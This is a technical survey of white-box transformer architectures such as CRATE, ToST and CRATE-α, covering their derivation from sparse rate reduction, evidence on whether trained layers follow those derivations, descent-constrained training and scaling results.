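The step uses Y both as the signal to encode and as the initial guess for its code. If D is exactly orthogonal, the expression inside the ReLU equals (1 − η)Y + ηDᵀY − ηλ. Yu and colleagues use η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1 by default, which gives 0.9Y + 0.1DᵀY − 0.01. Solving the same problem completely would instead give ReLU(DᵀY − λ), which has no separate Y term.

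Yu and colleagues describe their own argument for this block as "high-level and heuristic", and they add a second derivation that works on R directly. It approximates the objective near Y with a simpler quadratic function and minimizes that. The result is

Z ← ReLU(cDᵀY − t)

where c is a number slightly above one and t is a threshold. This derivation assumes that the tokens have length one and are perpendicular to each other, which they expect to hold when the network still has its random starting weights. The resulting block resembles the ISTA step without the part that carries Y forward. A network built with it reached 68.6% on ImageNet, compared with 70.8% for the ISTA version.

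### A CRATE layer beside a standard one

In a standard layer, the query, key, value and output matrices usually have d² weights each across all heads. The MLP normally has 4d neurons, so it uses 4d² weights to compute them and another 4d² to return to d dimensions. The table leaves out the small number of biases and normalization weights.

| Part of the layer | Standard transformer | CRATE as derived | CRATE as built |
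|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | three matrices, 3d² | one shared matrix, d² | one shared matrix, d² |
| Output of attention | d² | the shared matrix again | separate matrix W, d² |
| MLP or ISTA block | two matrices, 8d² | D, d² | D, d² |
| Total | 12d² | 2d² | 3d² |

The ISTA block therefore has an eighth as many weights as the MLP it replaces, or 0.59 million weights instead of 4.72 million for token vectors with 768 entries. A whole CRATE layer has as many weights as a standard layer half as wide. Yu and colleagues compare networks of similar total size, such as a CRATE with 22.8 million parameters and a vision transformer with 22.05 million.

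The layers also differ in what they can compute. CRATE's attention scores are symmetric before the softmax, like those in Yang and colleagues' energy-based design. The values come from the same matrix as the queries and keys, so a head can only pass on the coordinates it used to compare the tokens. A standard head can select a word by its grammatical role and pass on its meaning, but a CRATE head could do this only if a single subspace contained both kinds of information. The trainable matrix W partly lifts this restriction by letting a head write its result outside its own subspace.

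CRATE departs further from a standard transformer in how it treats the residual stream. A standard MLP only adds its output to the stream. CRATE's ISTA block puts the stream itself inside the ReLU, so it sets every entry that falls below the threshold to zero. The intended meaning of each coordinate also changes from layer to layer. After layer 3, the seventh entry is meant to measure how much of the seventh atom in that layer's dictionary the token contains, and layer 4 has a different dictionary.

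### Replacing pairwise attention with averages

Yu and colleagues consider their choices the simplest available, and they consider a different block equally acceptable if it plays the same conceptual role. Later designs use other blocks. CRATE compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of the input quadruples the number of comparisons. *Token Statistics Transformer* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) derives a block whose computation grows only in proportion to the length. The resulting network is called ToST, and Buchanan and colleagues include the derivation in their textbook.

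They start with an upper bound on the log-determinant that uses only a matrix's diagonal entries. Suppose two tokens lie on a slanted line, at (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71). With α = 4 as before, I + αZZᵀ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its determinant is 9, but the product of its diagonal entries is 25, so the bound is 2.32 bits while the true rate is 1.58. Rotating the axes by 45° to follow the line changes the diagonal entries to 9 and 1, which makes the bound exact. In general, the bound is exact when the axes match the directions in which the tokens vary. Finding new axes for every input would be impractical, so Wu and colleagues keep the axes fixed after training and have each layer move the tokens to reduce the bound.

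The gradient of the bound contains no inverse. It leads to the update

z ← z − (τ/N) Σₖ πₖUₖΛₖUₖᵀz

where τ sets the step size and πₖ is the estimated probability that the token belongs to group k, which is higher when more of the token lies in that subspace. Λₖ is a diagonal matrix with one number for each direction in the subspace. If s is the average squared coordinate of the group's tokens in a direction, that number is c/(1 + cs), with c = d/ε². Suppose c = 4, τ/N = 0.2 and there is only one group. A direction with s = 1 keeps 84% of its value, while a direction with s = 0.01 keeps 23%. The block preserves the directions that the group uses heavily and suppresses the others.

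This is a major change to attention because a token can no longer copy information from another particular token. The other tokens affect z only through the averages in Λₖ, which rescale coordinates that z already has. The bound requires orthogonal matrices, which Wu and colleagues say they do not enforce in practice. They leave most of the surrounding architecture unchanged, so the derivation covers the attention block and not the whole layer.

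### Attention as denoising

Yu and colleagues also reach attention by another route. Suppose a single token comes from one of the K subspaces and someone adds Gaussian noise to it. If the noise is small and a condition on the sizes of the Gaussians holds, the best estimate of the clean token is approximately

Σₖ wₖUₖUₖᵀz, where the weights wₖ come from a softmax over ‖Uₖᵀz‖²/2σ²

Here σ is the noise level. The formula projects the token onto each subspace and gives the most weight to the subspace that fits best. It looks like attention with K heads and a single token, except that its softmax weights subspaces rather than tokens. In the longer version of their paper, Yu and colleagues run the denoising in reverse to derive a decoder, which turns representations back into data with nearly the same kind of layer.

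*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) builds a whole network from this idea. Each layer computes Z + η·MSSA(Z), with no MLP or ISTA block. The paper also proves that the layer removes noise under a model in which each token has random Gaussian coordinates of variance 1 in its own subspace and stray coordinates of variance δ² in all the others. For a group of tokens that share a subspace, the signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the part inside that subspace divided by the size of the part outside. According to the theorem, every layer multiplies this ratio by 1 + ητ, where τ is a threshold inside the attention block. With η = 0.5 and τ = 0.6 the factor is 1.3, so twelve layers would improve the ratio about 23-fold.

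The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The subspaces are mutually perpendicular and have the same dimension p, and every group has the same number of tokens.
- The layer uses the true subspaces. In a real network, training has to find them.
- p is large enough relative to the logarithm of the number of tokens. For an input of 1,024 tokens, the condition on τ alone requires p to be at least 25.
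- The stray coordinates are small, with δ at most of the order of √(log N / p).
- After the softmax, the block sets every weight of τ or less to zero and every larger weight to τ, where τ is above one half.

The result holds with high probability when the number of tokens is large. The proof depends on the assumption about τ. Softmax weights add up to one, so at most one weight per token can exceed one half. In the head for the token's own subspace, only the weight the token gives to itself survives, and in the other heads none does. The layer therefore enlarges the part of each token inside its subspace and leaves the noise unchanged, and no information passes between tokens. Wang and colleagues trained their networks with an ordinary softmax, which does mix tokens, so the theorem does not describe those networks.

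Requiring perpendicular subspaces also limits how many there can be. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 12 subspaces of 64 dimensions. Wang and colleagues connect their model to superposition, which relies on directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and they expect the proof to extend to nearly perpendicular subspaces. They also call the model idealized and suggest that standard attention, with its separate matrices, may better handle the more complicated tokens of real language models.

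### Changing the objective itself

In CRATE, ToST and the attention-only transformer, sparse rate reduction or the denoising model determines the form of the layer, but the network trains on a different task, such as classifying images or predicting the next token. In *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (August 2026), Bai, Wang and colleagues moved one part of the objective used to derive the layer into the training loss, in a design they call AoT-ADMM.

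LeJEPA trains image networks without labels. It rewards a network for giving similar vectors to different crops of the same picture, and penalizes it if the vectors as a whole do not follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. Bai and colleagues use this penalty in place of the expansion term R(Z). They prove that, for a fixed total variance, the coding rate and the part of the penalty that depends on variances and correlations have the same optimum. Near that optimum, both worsen in proportion to the squared distance from it. They acknowledge that the two objectives differ. The penalty also restricts the distribution's shape beyond its variances and correlations, and it applies to the vectors that LeJEPA compares, which need not be the tokens inside the network.

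This leaves compression and sparsity for the layers. Bai and colleagues replace the count of nonzero entries with the sum of absolute values, as in CRATE, and then use a standard algorithm called ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers). It keeps two versions of the tokens, Z for compression and V for sparsity, along with a running total B of the differences between them:

Z ← (1 − a − b)Z + a·MSSA(Z) + b(V − B)

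V ← ReLU(Z + B − θ)

B ← B + Z − V

In each round, AoT-ADMM takes one gradient step on the compression problem, using CRATE's approximation of the gradient, whereas ADMM would normally solve the problem fully. Training adjusts the coefficients a and b. The sparsity step applies the threshold directly to each entry, so it needs no dictionary. That removes one of the three d × d matrices in a CRATE layer, and Bai and colleagues report about 31% fewer parameters overall.

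*PRISM* (Huang, 2026), a design for language models, changes the objective in another way. The aim is to raise the coding rate in signal subspaces and lower it in noise subspaces. Each layer adds the output of the signal heads and subtracts λ times the output of the noise heads. In the smaller experiment, λ rises from 0.01 to 0.1 during training, so the subtraction stays fairly weak.

PRISM also encodes position differently in its signal heads and noise heads. Many language models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the token's position, so that the attention score between two tokens depends on the distance between them. A constant, often 10,000, controls how much the rotation slows from one pair of coordinates to the next. Huang multiplies it by π for the signal heads and divides it by π for the noise heads, giving about 31,400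 and 3,180. The signal heads therefore have slower rotations, which should suit long-range connections, while the noise heads have faster ones, which should suit local patterns. Huang conjectures that the irrational factor keeps the two kinds of head from synchronizing over long texts.

CRATE and PRISM both add a subspace's attention output to the tokens, but Yu and colleagues interpret this step in CRATE as lowering the coding rate in that subspace, while Huang interprets it in PRISM as raising the rate. CRATE's derivation multiplies the old tokens by (1 − κβ) to shrink them before adding the attention output, but the final form of the layer omits that factor. Which interpretation is right depends on the trained matrices and on how the network rescales its tokens, so it can't be determined from the layer's formula alone.

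### What "white-box" and "fully interpretable" mean

Yu and colleagues call a network white-box if "the motivation and structure of each network layer is well understood", meaning that each layer approximates a step that improves a chosen objective. They describe CRATE as "fully interpretable mathematically" in its objective, operations and learned representation. The objective is a formula whose terms have stated purposes, and each operation approximates a step that improves part of it. The representation is interpretable geometrically, because ideal token vectors would lie in separate subspaces and have few nonzero entries.

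Of the three promises, the derivation fulfils only that of a known mathematical step. It doesn't link any subspace or dictionary atom to a concept a person would recognise. If an auditor asked why CRATE had labelled a picture "ambulance", the derivation would support an answer such as "head 5 moved these patches closer to its subspace", but wouldn't show what the subspace represents. It doesn't guarantee a traceable computation either. The sparsity penalty limits the number of active entries, but D and Uₖ can be full matrices, and each head can connect every pair of tokens. PRISM comes closest to naming concepts, since Huang identifies signal with meaning and noise with local syntax. Those labels come from Huang's interpretation and the position encoding, and the coding rate would be the same without the labels.

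Whether each layer performs a known step depends on training. Yu and colleagues separate the forward pass, in which each layer optimizes its objective, from backpropagation, which learns the subspaces and dictionaries. Every layer has its own Uₖ and therefore its own compression term, so the layers don't share a single objective. Hoover and colleagues avoided this problem by running one block repeatedly. Yu and colleagues argue that each layer needs its own matrices because it receives tokens with a different distribution, and that the learned matrices "retain their interpretation" as subspaces and dictionaries. The derivation needs those subspaces to be nearly perpendicular and D to be nearly orthogonal, but their published code trains both as ordinary weight matrices, without enforcing either condition.

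## After training, do the layers still perform the steps they were derived from?

If every layer of an unrolled network takes one step of the optimization algorithm it was derived from, the quantity that the algorithm minimizes should fall from one layer to the next. Researchers can test this prediction. Yu and colleagues relied on it when they wrote that CRATE's learned matrices keep their interpretation, and an auditor who treated the output of layer 5 as the algorithm's fifth estimate would rely on it too. LISTA is the easiest network to check, because researchers can compute the right answer and measure how far each layer's output is from it.

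### Idle layers in a trained LISTA

Hadou and colleagues trained a ten-layer LISTA on 32,000 small greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10 and tested it on 10,000 others. Each photograph was a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the dictionary had 1,228 random atoms. To get the correct codes, they ran ordinary ISTA for 10,000 iterations on every image.

The tenth layer's output was very close to the correct code, but the distance to that code stayed about the same from one intermediate layer to the next. The LASSO objective also stayed about the same, although a true ISTA step would have lowered it. The sum of absolute values in the code, which the LASSO penalizes, hardly changed between the first layer and the ninth. Hadou and colleagues conclude that a standard LISTA can find the solution in two layers. The other layers are structured like ISTA steps but don't have the same effect. Training the layers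 one at a time, or adding them gradually, gave much the same pattern.

The difference appears when something disturbs the calculation, though the accuracy of the final output would not otherwise reveal it. In a smaller example, Hadou and colleagues added noise to the estimate at the third step of a least-squares problem. Gradient descent recovered, since each of its steps moves downhill from the current estimate. The unrolled network finished farther from the optimum than it had started. Its later layers had only ever received the estimates that its earlier layers normally produce, so training had not required them to work from any others.

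Sometimes the middle layers do improve the output. Hadou and colleagues also trained a five-layer network to fill in a missing central square in photographs of faces. With ordinary training, the pictures improved gradually from layer to layer. But each layer was also supposed to make the picture more plausible by reducing the length of a vector that an internal generative model computes from the picture, and that length fluctuated across the layers. The network therefore followed only one half of its derivation, and nobody could have told which half from the pictures alone.

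### A missing term in CRATE's attention step

CRATE's derivation includes several approximations, so even with ideal matrices, a layer might not perform the step it was derived from. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, argue that this happens in the attention block. They find that the block raises the compression term Rᶜ, which it should lower.

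Their argument uses the eigenvalues of the matrix I + βGₖ, where Gₖ contains the dot products between tokens in subspace k. The logarithm of a determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so Rᶜ is a sum of terms ½ log λ, one for each eigenvalue λ. The logarithms are natural, which changes Rᶜ only by a constant factor. Every λ is at least 1, and lowering Rᶜ means bringing the eigenvalues down towards 1.

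CRATE's derivation replaces a matrix inverse with the start of its series expansion. In terms of eigenvalues, this replaces ½ log λ with

½(λ − 1) − ¼(λ − 1)²

The final form of the layer, Z + MSSA(Z), leaves out the part of the update that comes from ½(λ − 1). The table gives the slope of each expression at two values of λ.

| Expression | Slope at λ = 1.5 | Slope at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ log λ, the true cost | +0.33 | +0.17 |
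| Both terms of the series | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| −¼(λ − 1)² alone, as in the final layer | −0.25 | −1.00 |

Gradient descent moves against the slope. At λ = 1.5 the true slope is positive, so a correct step makes λ smaller. But the slope of the one remaining term is negative, so a step based on it makes λ larger and raises the true cost. The last column shows a separate problem, which is that the series is accurate only near λ = 1. Once λ passes 2, even the two terms together give a slope with the wrong sign.

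Hu and colleagues then ran the attention update by itself for 12 layers on 196 random tokens of 384 dimensions, with random orthonormal matrices for six subspaces. They measured Rᶜ before and after each update, using the same subspaces both times, and it rose at every layer. An exact gradient step lowered Rᶜ, but a step based on both terms of the series raised it, which fits the table. If the tokens' entries have a variance of about one, the eigenvalues in this test start in the tens and reach several hundred, far beyond the range where the series works.

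### Longer tokens or looser ones?

Hu and colleagues did not test the version of the step that appears partway through the derivation, (1 − κβ)Z + κβ·MSSA(Z). In this formula, the factor (1 − κβ) shrinks the old tokens and retains the contribution of ½(λ − 1), while the softmax inside MSSA keeps the attention weights from growing with the eigenvalues. None of the five updates they compared has both the softmax and the shrinking factor.

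The earlier pair of tokens, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), shows how much this matters. As before, the subspaces are the two axes, with β = 1 and κ = 0.5. The table follows the first token and gives Rᶜ for the pair in bits. The last column gives Rᶜ after rescaling the tokens to their original length, which is roughly what a normalization layer does.

| Update | First token | Rᶜ | Rᶜ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
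| None | (1, 0.2) | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Exact gradient step | (0.83, 0.11) | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| (1 − κβ)Z + κβ·MSSA(Z) | (1, 0.10) | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Z + MSSA(Z), the final form | (2, 0.21) | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Z − MSSA(Z), with the sign reversed | (0, 0.19) | 0.05 | 0.81 |

The final form nearly doubles Rᶜ, as Hu and colleagues would predict. In this example, the whole increase comes from lengthening the tokens. The tokens also turn towards the first axis, as the derivation intends, and rescaling them to their original length leaves Rᶜ slightly lower than at the start. A full CRATE layer normalizes the tokens before its ISTA block, so the attention block could raise Rᶜ and still help gather tokens around their subspaces. But an example with two tokens can't show that this happens in a real network. The objective as written also depends on token length, and the derivation doesn't include normalization.

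Some later designs avoid the problem of the missing term. ToST has no inverse to approximate, and AoT-ADMM restores a factor that shrinks the old tokens. Both replace CRATE's attention step, so the original step still omits the term.

### The output matrix and accuracy

Hu and colleagues also tested how staying closer to the derivation affects a network's accuracy. They write that replacing the derived output matrix with a separately trained matrix W "contaminates the framework and sacrifices the mathematical interpretability".

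They named three alternatives. CRATE-C (for "conceptual") uses the derived matrix. CRATE-N (for "negative") also uses it but subtracts the attention output, which reverses the faulty step. CRATE-T combines the subspace matrices into one large matrix and transposes it, which the derivation does not justify. They also tried an identity matrix and a random matrix that stays fixed during training. They trained all the networks, each with 12 layers and a width of 384, to classify images from CIFAR-10 and, in some cases, CIFAR-100.

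| Network | Output matrix | Parameters | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | as derived | 3.94 million | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| Fixed | random, untrained | 3.94 million | 80.73% | – |
| CRATE-N | as derived, subtracted | 3.94 million | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| Identity | none | 3.94 million | 83.18% | – |
| CRATE-T | transposed | 3.94 million | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE | separately trained | 5.71 million | 86.67% | 62.40% |

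The network with the derived matrix and the derived sign is the least accurate, almost four points below the one with a random output matrix. The two most accurate networks write their attention results in directions that have no meaning in the derivation. A head in these networks still reads a token's coordinates in one subspace, but its output can no longer be described as moving the token towards that subspace.

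Hu and colleagues take CRATE-N's advantage over CRATE-C as a sign that following the objective more faithfully helps. But in the two-token example, reversing the sign lowers Rᶜ by removing what the tokens share and leaving the small part in which they differ. The derivation describes a step that does the opposite, removing some of what a token does not share with the others. So CRATE-N may be more accurate for reasons unrelated to compression.

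### Two sets of measurements from trained networks

The attention test used random matrices and left out half of each layer. To see what complete networks do, Hu and colleagues calculated the cost

λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z)

after every layer of CRATE and its variants, at different stages of training. This is the sparse rate reduction objective with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

Before training, the cost fell almost steadily through the first nine layers and rose in the last three. The full layers therefore made progress even though the attention update alone had gone the wrong way. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA block does some of the compressing, but they leave that question for later work. As training went on, the cost at each layer rose in all four networks, except in the last few layers of CRATE-C. They explain the rise by suggesting that an untrained network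 compresses too much and discards information it needs to tell the classes apart, so training moves the layers away from the objective to recover it.

Yu and colleagues had reported nearly the reverse. In CRATE models trained on ImageNet, they measured Rᶜ at the output of each attention block and the share of nonzero entries at the output of each ISTA block, averaging both over 1,000 images. In most cases, both fell as the layers got deeper. The last layer was an exception for sparsity, which they attributed to the classifier that follows it. Models with more layers did better on both measurements, and the pattern was similar at all four sizes. They also found that untrained networks optimized the two terms poorly and that training made them much better at it.

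Both findings could be correct, because the two groups measured different things.

Yu and colleagues left R(Z), the term that rewards tokens for spreading out, out of their ImageNet measurements. Rᶜ can fall while the complete objective gets worse, as happened in the first worked example for CRATE when two perpendicular tokens moved onto a single line. A network that squeezes all its tokens together would therefore do well on the ImageNet measurements despite doing badly on the complete objective.

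Yu and colleagues also compared one layer's attention output with the next layer's. An ISTA block and normalization lie between the two, and either could have caused the fall. Each layer also has its own subspaces, so Rᶜ could be lower at layer 8 than at layer 7 because the tokens moved or because the same tokens have a lower rate in layer 8's subspaces. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in their attention test, but when they measured trained networks, they again compared one layer's output with another's.

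The most direct test would measure Rᶜ just before and just after the attention block in a trained CRATE layer, using the same subspaces and with the tokens at the same length. Neither paper reports this test. Without it, the evidence shows that tokens tend to become more compressed and sparser through a trained network, but not whether the attention block, which is supposed to compress them, is responsible.

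The derivation assumes that the subspaces are perpendicular. Training does not enforce this, but when Yu and colleagues compared the learned matrices, they found that the subspaces were nearly perpendicular, and more so in deeper layers.

### Does the objective matter for accuracy?

Hu and colleagues looked for a link between the objective and how well a network performs on new images. They trained 64 networks, varying the architecture, width, batch size, learning rate and dropout, and checked whether networks with a lower value of the objective also had a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orderings agree completely, was 0.445 among networks of width 384 and 0.407 among those of width 768. At both widths, this was the highest correlation of the 23 measures they tried. The objective is therefore related to performance, but a correlation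 can't show that one causes the other.

As a more direct test, they also added the cost to the training loss. Penalizing it at the last layer raised CRATE's accuracy by 0.12 percentage points on both datasets, and CRATE-C's by somewhat more. Penalizing it at a randomly chosen layer each time lowered CRATE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.67% to 85.36%. So pushing this small network towards the objective used to derive it improved accuracy only slightly at best.

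### Requiring every layer to make progress

Hadou and colleagues address idle layers with the training constraint mentioned earlier. In their LISTA experiment, every layer had to reduce the average distance to the correct code by at least 5%. This condition is modest, since ten layers that only just met it would reduce the distance by 40% in total.

During training, each layer has its own penalty weight, which rises while the layer fails its condition and falls when the layer more than meets it. Hadou and colleagues also added random noise to each layer's output so that the next layer would learn to make progress from unusual starting points.

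The constrained LISTA network produced final codes as good as the ordinary network's and approached them gradually. The LASSO objective also fell from layer to layer, although the constraint did not include it. When Hadou and colleagues added noise to the images and recomputed the correct codes, the constrained network's errors grew slowly. The ordinary network did worse at every noise level, and the gap widened as the noise increased. Training with noise but without constraints did not give this protection.

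In another run, Hadou and colleagues left the first layer unconstrained and constrained the other nine. The nine constrained layers learned to descend, but the first layer increased both the distance to the correct code and the LASSO objective. They infer that the direction of an unconstrained layer is largely arbitrary.

The guarantee that a constrained network keeps returning to a region near the optimum is fairly loose. For a version of the constraint that uses the size of the objective's gradient, the region is where this gradient is at most

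(1/ε)(ζ + δM/(1 − δ))

on average. Here ε is the required reduction per layer, ζ is the error from training on a limited number of examples, δ is the probability that a layer fails its condition by more than ζ, and M is the largest possible gradient. With ε at 5%, the bound is twenty times the quantity in brackets. A stricter condition would make the region smaller, but training might not be able to satisfy it.

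### Descent constraints in transformers

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues adapted the method to transformers. An ordinary transformer makes a prediction only at the end, so they applied its final classifier to the output of every layer and required the average loss to fall by a set fraction at each layer. They also had to cap the loss at the first layer, because a network could otherwise meet the conditions by starting with a very high loss that was easy to reduce.

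One of their networks was RoBERTa, a 24-layer pretrained language model, which they trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. After ordinary training, its loss stayed high until the last few layers, with a spike at layer 19. After constrained training, the loss fell smoothly across the layers. The constrained network also kept more of its accuracy when they added noise to the word vectors. Making the constraints stricter raised accuracy under heavy noise from 65% to over 75% and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by less than 0.3%.

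The constraints made much less difference to a network derived from an optimization problem, the transformer that Yang and colleagues had built from an energy function. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues scored each network by the area under its curve of accuracy against noise level. Without noise in training, the constraints raised RoBERTa's score on the film reviews from 1.651 to 1.797. The energy-based transformer's score rose from 1.707 to 1.719 with three layers and from 1.670 to 1.672 with nine.

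They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to follow instructions. A GPT-5 judge compared answers from the constrained and unconstrained versions and had no overall preference without noise. With strong noise added to the word vectors, it preferred the constrained version about 70% of the time.

All of these constraints apply to averages. On individual reviews, the loss fell in 70.8% of a constrained RoBERTa's layer-to-layer steps and stayed the same or rose in the rest. An auditor investigating one suspicious output therefore could not assume that every layer had improved the prediction for that input.

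Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues say the constraints add negligible computation, because training already produces the outputs they use. But each network needs several new settings, and a poor choice can make training fail. They trained 45 constrained versions of an unrolled transformer called DUST to remove noise from video. In four of them, training failed to find weights that met the constraints, and the average error ended above 100, compared with about 13 to 21 for the unconstrained versions.

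### Which quantity falls?

These constraints apply to the task loss, not to the energy from which the layer was derived, so a network can satisfy them without carrying out the algorithm used to derive it. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues expect an unrolled transformer to lower that energy by construction, but they did not constrain the energy itself. RoBERTa and Llama were not designed around such an energy and still met the constraints reasonably well, so meeting them is not evidence for any particular derivation.

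DUST shows that training can satisfy a constraint in an unhelpful way. Its design combines several terms, and the weights on two of them were originally learned. Training set one of those weights to zero, which met the descent constraints trivially. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues then fixed both weights in advance.

Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, give up the derived formula altogether. Their layers are small general-purpose graph networks, and only the descent constraints imposed during training make them behave like steps of an algorithm. The task is to minimize a quadratic function of 1,000 variables while obeying 812 linear limits. On 100 new problems, the network trained with descent constraints exceeded the limits by 0.024% on average, compared with 0.553% for the same network trained without them, but the value it reached was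 4.28% away from the optimum instead of 3.30%. Training took about four hours.

A CRATE layer's formula comes from an algorithm, but it is uncertain whether the trained layer makes the intended kind of progress. Hadou and Ribeiro's layers do make progress on average, but nobody knows in advance what calculation each one performs. An auditor could monitor their network's progress from layer to layer, but wouldn't have a description of what each layer does.

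### The sizes tested so far

The evidence on whether trained layers still follow their derivations comes from small networks. The variants in the accuracy table have 4 to 6 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues describe their analysis as limited in scale. The CRATE models that Yu and colleagues measured have between 6 and 78 million. Researchers have applied descent constraints to models with up to 8 billion parameters, but only to Llama, whose layers had no derivation to preserve.

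None of the three papers on descent constraints applies them to CRATE. To protect CRATE's intended semantics, the constraints would have to require each layer to lower the sparse rate reduction cost, not just the classification loss. Accuracy dropped when Hu and colleagues penalized that cost at random layers, which suggests that this requirement could widen the performance gap. Their network had under 6 million parameters, and it is hard to say whether the drop would grow or shrink in a larger one.

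## How do CRATE models perform as they grow, and what was changed to get there?

The first CRATE networks hardly improved with size. On ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, the Base model classified 70.8% of test images correctly and the Large model 71.3%, although Large has more than three times as many parameters. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced CRATE-α, a redesign intended to scale better.

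### A fair comparison for the original CRATE

Yang and colleagues compare CRATE Base's 70.8% with 84.0% for a standard vision transformer. The comparison is misleading because the standard network has 86.5 million parameters to CRATE's 22.8 million and first trained on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many photographs as ImageNet-1K. CRATE trained on ImageNet-1K alone, as did every network in the table below. The 72.4% comes from Wang and colleagues, and the last two figures come from Wu and colleagues.

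| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-1K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CRATE Base | 22.8 million | 70.8% |
| CRATE Large | 77.6 million | 71.3% |
| Standard, simple training recipe | 22 million | 72.4% |
| Standard, stronger recipe | 22.1 million | 79.8% |
| Standard, stronger recipe | 86.6 million | 81.8% |

At about 22 million parameters, CRATE therefore trails a standard network trained with a simple recipe by 1.6 points and one trained with a stronger recipe by 9.0. The two standard networks have essentially the same design, so the 7.4-point difference between them must come mostly from training. The simple recipe resembles CRATE's, so 1.6 points is the fairer estimate of the performance gap at this size. It is unclear how much CRATE would gain from the stronger recipe, which was designed for standard transformers.

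CRATE's stall, a gain of 0.5 points, looks a little less severe next to the results of a standard transformer. With the stronger recipe, the transformer gained only 2.0 points when its size roughly quadrupled, so ImageNet-1K alone leaves limited room for larger networks to improve.

### Three changes to the sparse coding block

Yang and colleagues suspected that the ISTA block, which is much smaller than the MLP it replaces, limited CRATE's performance, so they changed that block and kept the attention block the same. They tested each change on top of the previous ones, using a Base network that cuts each image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels. They trained the network on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K. In the table, Y is the output of the attention block and A is a sparse code for Y.

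| Block | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original ISTA block | ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ) | 68.5% |
| With an overcomplete dictionary | DA | 73.8% |
| With a separate output dictionary D̂ | D̂A | 75.8% |
| With a residual connection | Y + D̂A | 76.5% |

The overcomplete dictionary added 5.3 points. It has four times as many atoms as the tokens have dimensions, and the block computes the code in two ISTA steps, starting from zero:

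A₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀY − ηλ)

A = ReLU(A₁ + ηDᵀ(Y − DA₁) − ηλ)

The new block is more conventional as sparse coding than the original, but it fits the rest of CRATE's objective less well. The argument that the coding rate R stays constant relied on a nearly orthogonal dictionary, and 4d atoms cannot all be perpendicular in d dimensions. The block also outputs DA, a reconstruction of its input, instead of the code. Sparse rate reduction rewards zeros in the token vectors, but DA will usually have none, so only the code inside the block is sparse.

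A perfect reconstruction would leave the tokens unchanged. Any useful change the block makes must therefore come from the difference between DA and Y, which is due to the sparsity penalty and to stopping after two steps. In the earlier ISTA example, the wrong atom still had a nonzero coefficient after two steps, so the signal (1, 0) would be reconstructed as (0.74, 0.19).

The separate output dictionary added 2.0 points. With it, an atom can detect one pattern and write a different one into the token, so D̂A need not resemble Y. The LASSO problem now describes only how the block computes its code, not what the block does to the tokens. CRATE's designers had already departed from the derivation in the same way when they replaced the attention block's derived output matrix with a trained one.

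The residual connection added 0.7 points. Yang and colleagues offer an "intuitive interpretation", in which the block finds sparse patterns in the tokens and uses them to refine the tokens slightly. That description is reasonable, but the connection isn't derived from the objective. With a single shared dictionary, adding the reconstruction to Y would roughly double each token, so the connection makes sense only because D̂ can differ from the dictionary used to find the sparse patterns.

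Some of the eight points may also come from size, since the changes more than triple a Base network's parameters, from 22.8 million to 72.3 million. The natural control would be an original CRATE of that size with the same training. The original Large is close in size, but it scored 71.3% after training on the smaller dataset.

### How far is the new block from an MLP?

If the block stopped after one ISTA step, its output would be

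Y + D̂ReLU(ηDᵀY − ηλ)

This is an ordinary MLP with a ReLU. The columns of D are the neurons' input weights, the columns of D̂ are their output weights, and −ηλ is a shared bias. The only part of ISTA that remains is the second step, in which neurons with overlapping input weights suppress one another.

CRATE-α is also closer to a standard transformer in weight count, with 10d² weights per layer compared with 3d² in CRATE and 12d² in a standard transformer. The new block has 8d² of these, the same as a standard MLP. The remaining difference is in attention, where CRATE-α still uses one matrix for queries, keys and values.

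Yang and colleagues say the new architecture "still preserves the mathematical interpretability of the model". This is true in the limited sense that D and the two ISTA steps still have a sparse coding interpretation. But an ordinary ReLU MLP has nearly the same interpretation, as a single ISTA step followed by a separate output dictionary. If that is enough to make CRATE-α a white box, a standard MLP is nearly one too, and an auditor can infer little from the label about what they would gain by switching.

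The extra step also adds computation. The block multiplies by a large matrix four times, while an MLP does so twice. With 16 × 16 patches, CRATE-α Base needs 25.8 billion operations per image and processes 233 images a second, compared with 17.6 billion operations and 375 images a second for the standard Base model.

### Image results at larger sizes

CRATE-α becomes more accurate as it gets larger. The table shows its accuracy on ImageNet-1K after training on ImageNet-21K. Smaller patches give the network more detail because they divide the same image into more tokens, 784 at patch size 8 compared with 49 at patch size 32.

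| CRATE-α | Parameters | Patch size 32 | Patch size 16 (Base) or 14 (Large) | Patch size 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 72.3 million | 76.5% | 81.2% | 83.2% |
| Large | 253.8 million | 80.2% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

At patch size 8, CRATE-α Base is 3.7 points ahead of the best earlier CRATE, which reached 79.5%. This gain is less than half the gain at patch size 32.

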